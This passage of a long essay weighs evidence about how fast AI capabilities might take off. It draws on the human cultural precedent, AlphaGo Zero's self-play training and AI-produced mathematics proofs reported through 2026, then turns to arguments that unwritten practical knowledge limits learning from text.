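Hanson, who is sometimes cited in support of slow progress, doubts that a single team could race ahead of everyone else in a few weeks. He does not claim that culture would hold the whole world to its present speed. He said in the debate that he and his opponent were arguing about how local the change would be, not how fast it might eventually become. In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster with industry, and that a similar transition would make the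 world economy double every week to every month. (Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those ratios gives a slower range, about three weeks to three months.) With one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

He even granted one route to a sudden local jump. If engineers scanned a human brain and ran it on a computer, a nearly correct model might do nothing useful, while a correct one would immediately know everything the original person knew. If computing were cheap by then, whoever got it right first could run many fast copies. Copying that knowledge would take very little time, even though it had taken a lifetime and a civilization to build up.

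Yudkowsky gives culture an important role in what came later. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he doubts that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much useful thought in an age without writing. He values farming mainly because settled life led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing, which let people keep knowledge outside their heads. In his account, too, the brain did not change at this stage, and the gain came from storing and transmitting knowledge better.

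### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues for a gradual take-off on the ground that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. Somebody should therefore build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI first, and that version would already transform the world. Chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample to this principle, because they look like a slightly worse version of humans but have not transformed the world.

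Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that made humans powerful. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, quotes his argument at length and examines it. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up culture. Some simple change might have made chimpanzees far better at all three, but selection would have favoured it only weakly. Once our ancestors began to live in ways that rewarded these abilities, selection began to favour them more strongly, and they improved quickly.

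Horse breeding can show the same pattern on a small scale. Suppose a breeder selects only for colour for fifty years and then starts selecting for speed. Someone who has been timing the horses will see their speed suddenly begin to rise, even though the breeder has become no better at his job and has only started selecting for a quality he used to ignore.

Christiano gives two reasons why evolution would not select for culture for so long. Natural selection does not favour a skill for its value to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, whereas much of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the group. Someone who teaches a neighbour to make a better spear may gain little from it. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and constantly test for usefulness. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, even if qualities that nobody is measuring change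 abruptly.

If the argument succeeds, the human precedent no longer supports predictions of a sudden leap in AI capability. Progress could still be fast, since Ngo remarks that the continuous take-off Christiano has in mind is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### Whether developers would miss something too

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tested the argument by asking whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. He put the probability of yes at 50 per cent for the first question and 30 per cent for the second, but stressed how hard it is to give either question a precise meaning.

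He also considered why no other animal has anything like human language or teaching. He gave 45 per cent to the explanation that selection did not directly favour these skills, 40 per cent to the explanation that they would not have been very useful to animals with less general ability, and 15 per cent to the explanation that they were too complex for such animals to acquire. These percentages are his rough personal estimates of which explanation matters most, and he did not calculate them.

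Only the missing-selection explanation fits Christiano's argument well, and it has to account for the many animals that help one another at some disadvantage to themselves. Such behaviour can begin among relatives, who share genes, and then spread. Early forms of teaching could have done the same. If instead culture was of little use below a certain level of ability, its value would have risen steeply above that level, however well evolution had been selecting for it. Better copying might produce such a rise, since a modest improvement in fidelity can greatly lengthen the time a skill survives, and so might larger social groups. If language first required other complex abilities, an AI that acquired those abilities might also gain the next one quickly.

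Readers of the essay disagreed about what the answers would imply. One argued that if Christiano needs a yes to both questions, and the questions are independent, his argument has a 15 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.3) of holding, which ought to count heavily in favour of a fast take-off. The reply was that the dispute had become a rebuttal of a rebuttal, too far from the original question to change anyone's view of it much. Other readers thought that a simple change to chimpanzees would support a fast take-off by showing that small changes can have enormous effects.

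Their confusion is understandable, because a change's simplicity has two opposing effects. It makes a large jump possible, but it also makes people looking for the change more likely to have found it early. Which effect is stronger depends on how well AI developers search, and they can miss things. Ngo's example is that researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple ones. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

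Some features of modern AI make such oversights more likely to end in a jump. An optimization procedure adjusts a neural network's internal values, so developers do not design most of what goes on inside it and understand only part of the result. A missing high-level idea may therefore be hard to notice. Developers may also train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. Those other abilities would then be in roughly the same position as culture among chimpanzees.

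Cheap computing could make progress either steadier or more uneven. If computing and ideas are substitutes, meaning that more of one can replace the other, steady growth in computing sustains progress between new ideas. If they are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, an idea that arrives late can use a large amount of idle computing and has a bigger effect than it would have had earlier. Ngo thought that in AI research the two had probably been moving from substitutes towards complements, though he was very unsure.

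A more fundamental objection appears in the discussion below the essay. Even if developers searched as badly as evolution did, they would judge each system by its usefulness, and a poor search for usefulness can still make systems gradually more useful. The objection is partly right, but usefulness to today's customers is not the same as the ability to do everything a civilization does. Developers could steadily increase usefulness while that broader ability stayed low and then rose abruptly.

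### Thresholds and the people who fill gaps

The disagreement became more direct in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a transcript of their conversation. Ngo said that he had once found the human precedent fairly compelling, but found it less so after looking at the details. He argued that part of the human rise came from a sharp cultural shift, and that nothing like it would occur in AI training.

Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages humans lacked. Nobody can enlarge a brain at will or join several together, but a developer may be able to run more and more of an AI. Ngo objected that, at the time, it was quite difficult to give a trained network more computing power while it ran. Yudkowsky expected researchers to invent designs that could use the extra computing power, and they have since done so, for example by training models to reason at length before they answer.

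Yudkowsky also argued for expecting thresholds in general. The human story contains one, whether it was communication, culture or something else, and he thought it would be a mistake to treat it as a unique oddity and then expect the history of AI to be smooth. He said that history looks simple only because nobody knows it yet, and he guessed that it has some strange thresholds of its own.

Ngo answered that AI systems, unlike our ancestors, develop among beings who can already do what the systems cannot, so people will fill the gaps. A program that writes well but cannot check facts is useful as soon as a human checks them, so its value rises a little with each improvement. Ngo thinks culture was a sharp threshold for humans because they had no such help, and that our ancestors would have risen more gradually if they had been able to learn from another intelligent species. Yudkowsky partly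 agreed but drew a different conclusion. He expects that before AI can bypass the human economy altogether, people will build industries that are mostly human with one added machine skill, and that these will have only a modest effect on total output.

Amdahl's law suggests how both could be right. People who still do part of the work at their own speed limit the pace of the whole job, just as waiting for trials does. If the AI takes over their part, only the trials limit its pace. Human help would make the AI's early gains smoother, but later gains could be more abrupt once it no longer needs that help.

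### Learning that died with the learner

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the researcher Quintin Pope (2023) gives a more exact account of what changed. He argues against the idea that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly broaden far beyond its training, which some writers call a "sharp left turn". In his account, each generation of animals learned a great deal, but nearly all of it was lost when they died because only genes carried information forward. Culture let humans keep part of what each generation had learned, and progress became much faster because learning within a lifetime had always been faster than evolution.

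Pope estimates that if a brain makes two adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The figure depends on guesses, above all the one part in 10,000 and the assumption that an adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as a step of evolution. It also fits the early record poorly, because toolmakers produced much the same kinds of hand axe for over a million years. Their tools would probably have changed sooner if the species had just begun to advance 100,000 times faster. Either people passed on very little of what they learned at that stage, or having a channel for passing it on was not enough.

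The rest of Pope's argument concerns AI training, where he finds no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing into a single large model, rather than training millions of learners for a billion steps each, deleting them all, and then making one small change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but it also uses far more computing than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest one. Saving all of that work would help a little, but it could not produce anything like the change from genes to culture.

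Pope does not rule out a fast take-off, because AI systems might speed up AI research or gather their own training data. His example of the second route is an AI that gets better at bioengineering by collecting and analysing biological data in a very fast cycle. He expects either route to give a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans, and he thinks developers can study both by experiment as they go. The biology example assumes that the cycle can run quickly, which depends on how long cells take to grow and how accurate the instruments are.

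A critic on the same forum rejects Pope's history as somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals already had ways besides genes to pass things on. Young animals imitate their parents, chemical signals and conditions in the womb affect development, and beavers inherit dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which suggests considerable capacity for imitation. The critic asks why such a large advantage would have gone unused if animals could already pass information to their young.

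He suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution. Brains may have had enough capacity for a long time and lacked only the first pieces of culture worth spreading. His toy example is a magic spell of 128 bits. Ancestors who are able to repeat it gain nothing until somebody happens on the right string, and then they gain a great deal at once. He does not claim that this happened, only that too little is known about the event to rule out a jump, and that Pope's conclusion depends on the mechanism being both understood and absent from AI.

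Most of the channels on the critic's list carry improvements poorly. A young beaver inherits a dam, but no record of how an earlier beaver improved it. A reader who made this objection proposed that Pope say animals' learning did not build up, rather than that it was lost. That weaker claim is plausible, and it still supports his contrast with the training of large models.

The contrast is less convincing for models in use, which Pope's calculation about training does not cover. The critic notes that a person could explain something new to GPT-4, open a fresh conversation and find that the model had kept none of it, rather as knowledge is lost when a generation dies without teaching its children. Developers can recover some of what is lost by saving conversations and training later models on them, or by giving a system written notes to consult. But a system used by millions of people encounters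 a great many situations, and better ways of retaining what it learns from them could improve its capability more than reusing old training runs would.

### What the cultural account implies for speed

Human culture can support the case for delay, because it took a long time to accumulate, and also the case for a sudden rise, because that accumulation begins only once a threshold is passed. Suppose that each person who has a skill passes it on to R others on average. After 50 generations, fewer than a tenth of the original number will have the skill if R is 0.95, but more than eleven times the original number will if R is 1.05. A slight improvement in teaching can therefore determine whether a population accumulates skills at all.

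Even so, 50 human generations are more than a thousand years. Knowledge builds up once the threshold is crossed, but how quickly depends on other factors. Early humans took about 25 years to raise each new generation of learners, lived in small groups and had no writing. Human brains did not grow in the last 10,000 years, yet the doubling time of human economies fell from centuries to about 15 years. The fastest part of the human rise followed changes in population and in how people stored and communicated knowledge, so it is poor evidence that a small change in the design of a mind produces great power within days. It is also not evidence that machines must be slow, since they avoid most of those delays.

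Which reading is right depends on whether AI systems still lack an ability they need to build up knowledge of their own. The ability to learn from their own trials, keep the results and pass them on intact is a better candidate than the ability to take in what others know, the threshold that chimpanzees never crossed. Developers train language models on human text from the start, so the models get the skill of learning from others together with the material to learn.

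If systems that retain a little of what they learn are already a little more useful, developers have a reason to improve retention step by step, as Christiano expects. If partial retention is worthless because errors accumulate faster than improvements, progress could look flat until that reverses. Even then, researchers could anticipate the change by measuring how much of a discovery survives from one system to the next and watching R approach one.

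Past that point, the pace would depend on how long each trial takes and how much the system learns from it. The 11,600 generations before farming are no basis for estimating either, and neither are the 400 generations of the move to the Arctic.

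## Go and mathematics, where a trial costs only computing

Board games are the easiest place to measure how long a trial takes and how much a learner learns from it, because a computer can play the whole game in software. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. People have played it for thousands of years and built up many opening sequences, proverbs and recorded games. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained a program called AlphaGo Zero, which used none of that knowledge. It began with random moves, and three days later it was stronger than the program that had beaten one of the best players in the world.

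### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind's earlier Go programs first learned to copy human experts by predicting their moves, then improved by playing against themselves. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how they then trained a program without human games.

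AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network. For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start out random, and training improves them by repeating a cycle.

1. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds in all. Each time it follows a line of play to a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate for that position, and credits the estimate to the moves that led there. This is called Monte Carlo tree search.
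2. The program plays a move that it tried often during the search. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.
4. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

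At each point in a line of play, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Q is the average estimate for the move so far, P is the probability the network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. T is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. A move gets a large bonus if the network gives it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it. As the tries add up, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q.

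The training in step 3 reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that keeps the network's internal values from growing too large. Here z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's forecast of z, π is the share of the search's tries that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The first part penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner, and the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's choices.

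The cycle works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network would choose without search. The network learns to imitate those moves, and its improvement makes the search better too, so there are always better moves to imitate.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the match against Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later shifted towards variations that nobody had known. It learned only late in its training about ladders, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn almost at once.

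The team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at guessing what a professional would play, but the self-taught program beat it within a day. Copying gave a faster start and a lower ceiling. (The win over AlphaGo Master is weaker evidence that human examples do harm, since Master also used features that its designers had built by hand.)

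### Where the time went

According to Silver and colleagues, people accumulated their knowledge of Go from millions of games. AlphaGo Zero also played millions, in a three-day run. A person who played five games a day for fifty years would finish about 91,000, so the run contained more than fifty such lifetimes of play, not counting the 1,600 lookaheads before every move. Nothing in the results suggests that the program learned more from each game than a person does. It went through the same kind of trial and error in far less time.

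At 0.4 seconds a move, a game of 200 moves takes 80 seconds, so 4.9 million such games played one after another would take more than 12 years. By a rough calculation, DeepMind's machines must have played about 1,500 games at once to finish in three days. The games came in rounds of 25,000, so there were about 196 rounds of about 22 minutes each. Only the rounds had to run in sequence, so they account for all the serial time.

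Now suppose that the result of each game took a year to arrive, like a fresh supply of autumn caribou skins. The 196 rounds would take 196 years, even if all the games in a round ran at the same time. (DeepMind chose the size of the rounds, and larger ones might have allowed it to use fewer.)

The program also needed exact rules. If it had to predict the board after each move, and each prediction had a 99 per cent chance of being right, its predicted board would still be correct after 50 moves in only about 60 per cent of cases. With exact rules, looking ahead in its calculations gives the same positions as playing the moves on a board. The fully trained program scored 5,185 when it looked ahead and 3,055 when it simply played the network's first choice, on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

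Finally, there was no doubt about who won each game. Errors in judging do more harm as the number of trials grows. A judge who wrongly accepts one bad argument in a thousand is reliable enough for a person who submits ten a year. But if a program submits a hundred thousand bad arguments, the judge will accept about a hundred of them, and training will then reinforce whatever produced them.

Other board games also meet these conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a program called AlphaZero. In the video game StarCraft II, by contrast, players see only part of the map and choose from far more actions. DeepMind's program for that game started by learning from human games.

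Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as support for his side of the debate with Hanson, because the program learned without centuries of accumulated human skill and played better as a result. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without such knowledge. He had a point, because nothing AlphaGo Zero learned was of use outside Go. The program also depended on human culture. Its network design came from research on image recognition, where people had found it through years of trials, and replacing the older kind of network with it improved AlphaGo by more than 600 Elo points.

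### Problems with a checker

Mathematics is a much broader field than Go, and parts of it meet the same conditions. Developers now train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that pass.

A checker can also guide a search without further training. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to generate changes to a computer program. It scores each new version automatically and keeps good ones as material for further changes. This is a small cultural evolution in software, with variation, selection and copying, and it can go through many generations in a day. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly. A computer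 can confirm such a result almost instantly by multiplying it out.

Proofs are harder to check, because a language model can write one that looks convincing but is wrong. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that establishing correctness was difficult without expert review. Lean, a programming language for proofs, removes part of this difficulty, because a computer can check every step of a proof once someone has translated it into Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, reports what they call the first large-scale evaluation of using language models to write Lean proofs for open problems.

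Scores rose quickly on problems that a program can mark. In July 2025, when Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, but these changes cannot plausibly explain most of the increase.

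This rise took 14 months, during which people designed new models, built data centres and trained one system after another. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in days, but it learned only one game, and its designers had finished their work before training began. A trained model can now produce a proof within hours, but that is weak evidence of how long developers need to build such a model.

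### How far the checking has got

OpenAI has been too quick to announce discoveries before. In October 2025, one of its managers said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The model had actually found published solutions that the person who maintains the list did not know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

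The results of August 2026 had better support. OpenAI reported that a version of Astra had solved ten problems, each open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) noted that the accompanying Lean files contained no unproved steps. OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model had produced the arguments, while people helped to prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. The company estimated that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing, but Willison (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

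On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unnamed internal model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a published result for roughly one problem in eleven. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so OpenAI could have tolerated even a low success rate.

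The errors began to appear within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign in one invalidated it and two others that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one that Lean had verified.

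By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thought that some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the proofs that had not been checked in Lean. Three withdrawals out of 722 do not give an error rate for these proofs, because nobody has read them all, so it is still uncertain which of these trials succeeded.

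Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to make sure that this is the statement they care about. In September, for example, OpenAI announced a solution to one form of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, although Hansen thought that the Lean version did solve the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* adds that, according to OpenAI, the company's models may have produced two different proofs.

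The later claims are larger, and people have checked them to different degrees.

- OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain problems. The company said that Lean had verified the result, but in early November *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that specialists had yet to give their judgement.
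- The same announcement included half of a problem about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The model claimed a proof that the theory is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had convened, declared themselves satisfied on 10 November after comparing the Lean statement with the original problem. They did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.
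- Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, report that Sutherland ran the check successfully on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, also requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.
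- On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions are hard to compute. Three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's version, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no record of a full check by mathematicians.

The machine's part of the checking is fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 hours to formalize and verify the solution. If solving the problem became instantaneous but formalizing and verifying the solution still took 17 hours, the whole job would be only about six times faster (105 divided by 17). But those 17 hours are also computing, so faster machines or better methods could shorten them too.

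People take much longer to understand a proof. Alpöge released only Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. This need not delay new proofs, because anyone can use a theorem that Lean has verified without knowing why it is true, much as cooks added ash to maize without knowing about niacin. A computer copies the proof without losing a step, though it would copy a badly chosen theorem statement just as exactly.

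Some mathematicians already work this way. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him technical complications in his own work, although he did not know whether anybody understood the proof. It had not yet been verified, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article.

### What the proofs were built on

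AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, but the mathematics systems first learned from the human literature. The Yang-Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and replaced a step that does not work with whole numbers. Claude then worked out how to complete the argument. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College called the result largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built.

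The origin of the Navier–Stokes solution is in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies the allegations. If the allegations are true, the 88 hours do not include an important part of the work.

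This reliance on earlier work makes the results weaker evidence about individual learning, because a system that had to rediscover all of modern mathematics might have got nowhere. It matters much less for speed, since an AI system already has the literature. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped to write the official statement of the Yang-Mills problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of skilled work on a known programme held the problem up for thirty years, and a company can now get that work by running more copies of a model.

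The systems may also be starting to accumulate results of their own. Root.cz reports that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that AI is now producing general tools as well as single answers. A news report published within days of the announcements is weak evidence for that. But if later proofs keep using the framework, the systems will have begun to build up mathematics faster than people can learn it.

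Even so, mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians have always been able to test a step by thinking about it, so they spent almost none of their time waiting for the outside world. In the terms of Amdahl's law, w was already close to zero, and faster thinking could speed up nearly all of the work. Centuries of slow progress in such a field are therefore a poor guide to how long a machine needs. We can also infer little from a machine's quick progress in mathematics about fields in which people spend half their time waiting.

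Useful results often lead back to those fields. OpenAI cautioned that turning its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis into faster algorithms would take significant further research, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. Witten does not expect the Yang-Mills proof to change how physicists work. He thinks the unsolved half of the problem, the mass gap, could matter more because it might explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. Nobody has done for the mass gap what Balaban did for the first half, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off. If an AI system solved it soon, that would be much better evidence that machines can do without a human head start in mathematics than any of the 2026 proofs.

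## Language models and the knowledge that is not written down

Mathematicians publish their proofs along with their theorems, so a program that learns from their papers gets the work itself. Most other work is recorded less fully. Negotiators may write memoirs and nurses may write case notes, but they leave out most of what they do, and they could not put some of it into words. A language model can learn from text only what people wrote down, and it has to learn the rest by trial and error.

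### How a model copies

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training. Developers take a passage of human text and have the model give a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the token that did come next more probable. This reduces a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.7 if p was 0.5 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The model acquires grammar, recipes and legal reasoning to the extent that they improve its predictions, without anyone choosing which facts or skills it should learn.

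Training a language model on human writing is social learning on an enormous scale. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in sixty years, while developers train large models on trillions of words within months. The people who wrote those words drew on millennia of trial and error, and the model repeats almost none of it.

In reinforcement learning, the model then learns from its own trials on tasks that can be scored, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers. To teach programming, developers can remove a feature from a software project, have the model recreate it, and run tests on the result. They call such a task, together with its scoring, an environment.

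When a system's attempts can be scored quickly and reliably, it can generate far more trials than the human examples it started with. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, think that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They expect further progress to come mainly from systems that learn from their own experience.

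### Whether copying ends at the human frontier

*Limits to Learning* argues that copying gives a learner a one-time gain, because a learner with nothing left to copy has to go back to trial and error. The essay compares this to child prodigies, who absorb existing techniques early and then usually plateau. On this view, whether someone plateaus at fifteen or twenty-five makes little difference. The essay accepts that AlphaGo Zero made a hard take-off in Go, but says this was possible only because self-play gave it almost unlimited data.

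Unlike a prodigy, who has usually mastered one field, a language model has copied something from every field. Even simple sifting of what it copied can make it more accurate than the people it learned from. Suppose eleven doctors each make the right diagnosis 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time, so a reader who went with the majority would do better than any of the eleven.

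Counting doesn't help if all the doctors make the same mistake. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on human thought from earlier periods. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, a thousand years ago in terms of God, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by forming hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that a system that only imitated people would have kept the way of thinking it was trained on. The argument is most convincing for the early dates, when the record contained few careful measurements. By Einstein's time it contained enough for someone to develop a new theory by thinking about old results.

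AI systems have produced examples of both outcomes in mathematics. The solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 found in October 2025 were already in print, so finding them was useful but added nothing to the record. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude announced a year later started from a 1969 method and, if the proof is correct, went well beyond it.

Outside mathematics, a new combination often has to wait for a test. An eighteenth-century reader with every cookery book and medical report, for example, could have noticed that pellagra was common among Europeans who ate maize without wood ash and rare among people in the Americas who added it. That would have been good reason to suspect, long before anyone knew of niacin, that the ash prevented pellagra. But it wouldn't have been proof, because the two populations differed in many other ways. Testing the suspicion would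 have meant changing what people ate and watching them for months.

Psychologists have tested more directly whether models can do more than copy. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes the models as efficient engines of imitation and compares them with young children. In one task, people and models chose the object that goes best with a drawing compass, such as a ruler. In another, they chose an object to draw a circle with when no compass was available, such as a teapot with a round bottom. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, children aged three to seven chose the useful object in the second task 85 per cent of the time and adults 95 per cent. Five language models scored between 59 and 83 per cent on the first task, but between 8 and 75 per cent on the second.

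Eunice Yiu concluded that models can summarize conventional wisdom but cannot improve on it as a young human can. Her results don't quite support such a general claim. The best model scored only ten points below the children and 67 points above the worst model, so most of the gap between the children and the worst model came from differences between models that had all learned by copying. Choosing a teapot from a short list is also very different from inventing a tool. The published version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, has "yet" in its subtitle, and the proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a permanent inability to improve on what people knew. However, those proofs come from a field where a machine can check its own work, so they don't show that models can now innovate with everyday objects.

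### Reed's case that practice cannot be skipped

*The Goodhart Singularity* is the most developed argument that unwritten knowledge will slow AI down. In it, Reed argues against the forecast that AI systems will take over AI research and soon afterwards become superhuman at everything without leaving the data centre. He quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's description of the extreme version, in which technologies that would have taken humans centuries arrive within months, weeks or days.

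He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and his evidence is that present systems are uneven. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet be nowhere near able to practise law and consistently lose at tic-tac-toe. Such gaps make sense if models get good at whatever they have practised, but would be surprising if models drew on a single general intelligence. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes each one as a week's work by an engineer who has spotted a failure in a leading model and sets out to correct it. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly reports that AI companies pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to popular tests, and that researchers mostly solve the domains they concentrate on.

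This is good evidence that practice matters to present models, but weaker evidence that practice takes a long time. If each failure takes one engineer a week to deal with, a thousand engineers could deal with ten thousand failures in ten weeks. A model that programs well could do part of that work. The method becomes slow only where the practice itself has to wait for something.

Reed next argues that AI companies lack material for practice because most tasks leave behind descriptions of the work but no record of people doing it. Players of the card game Dominion, for example, have written plenty of advice, and Claude can write more that looks convincing, but Claude is not very good at the game. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people say about a strategy, not for finding one that wins. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code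 is the great exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. He guesses that developing AI coding without the internet would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other work is still in that position.

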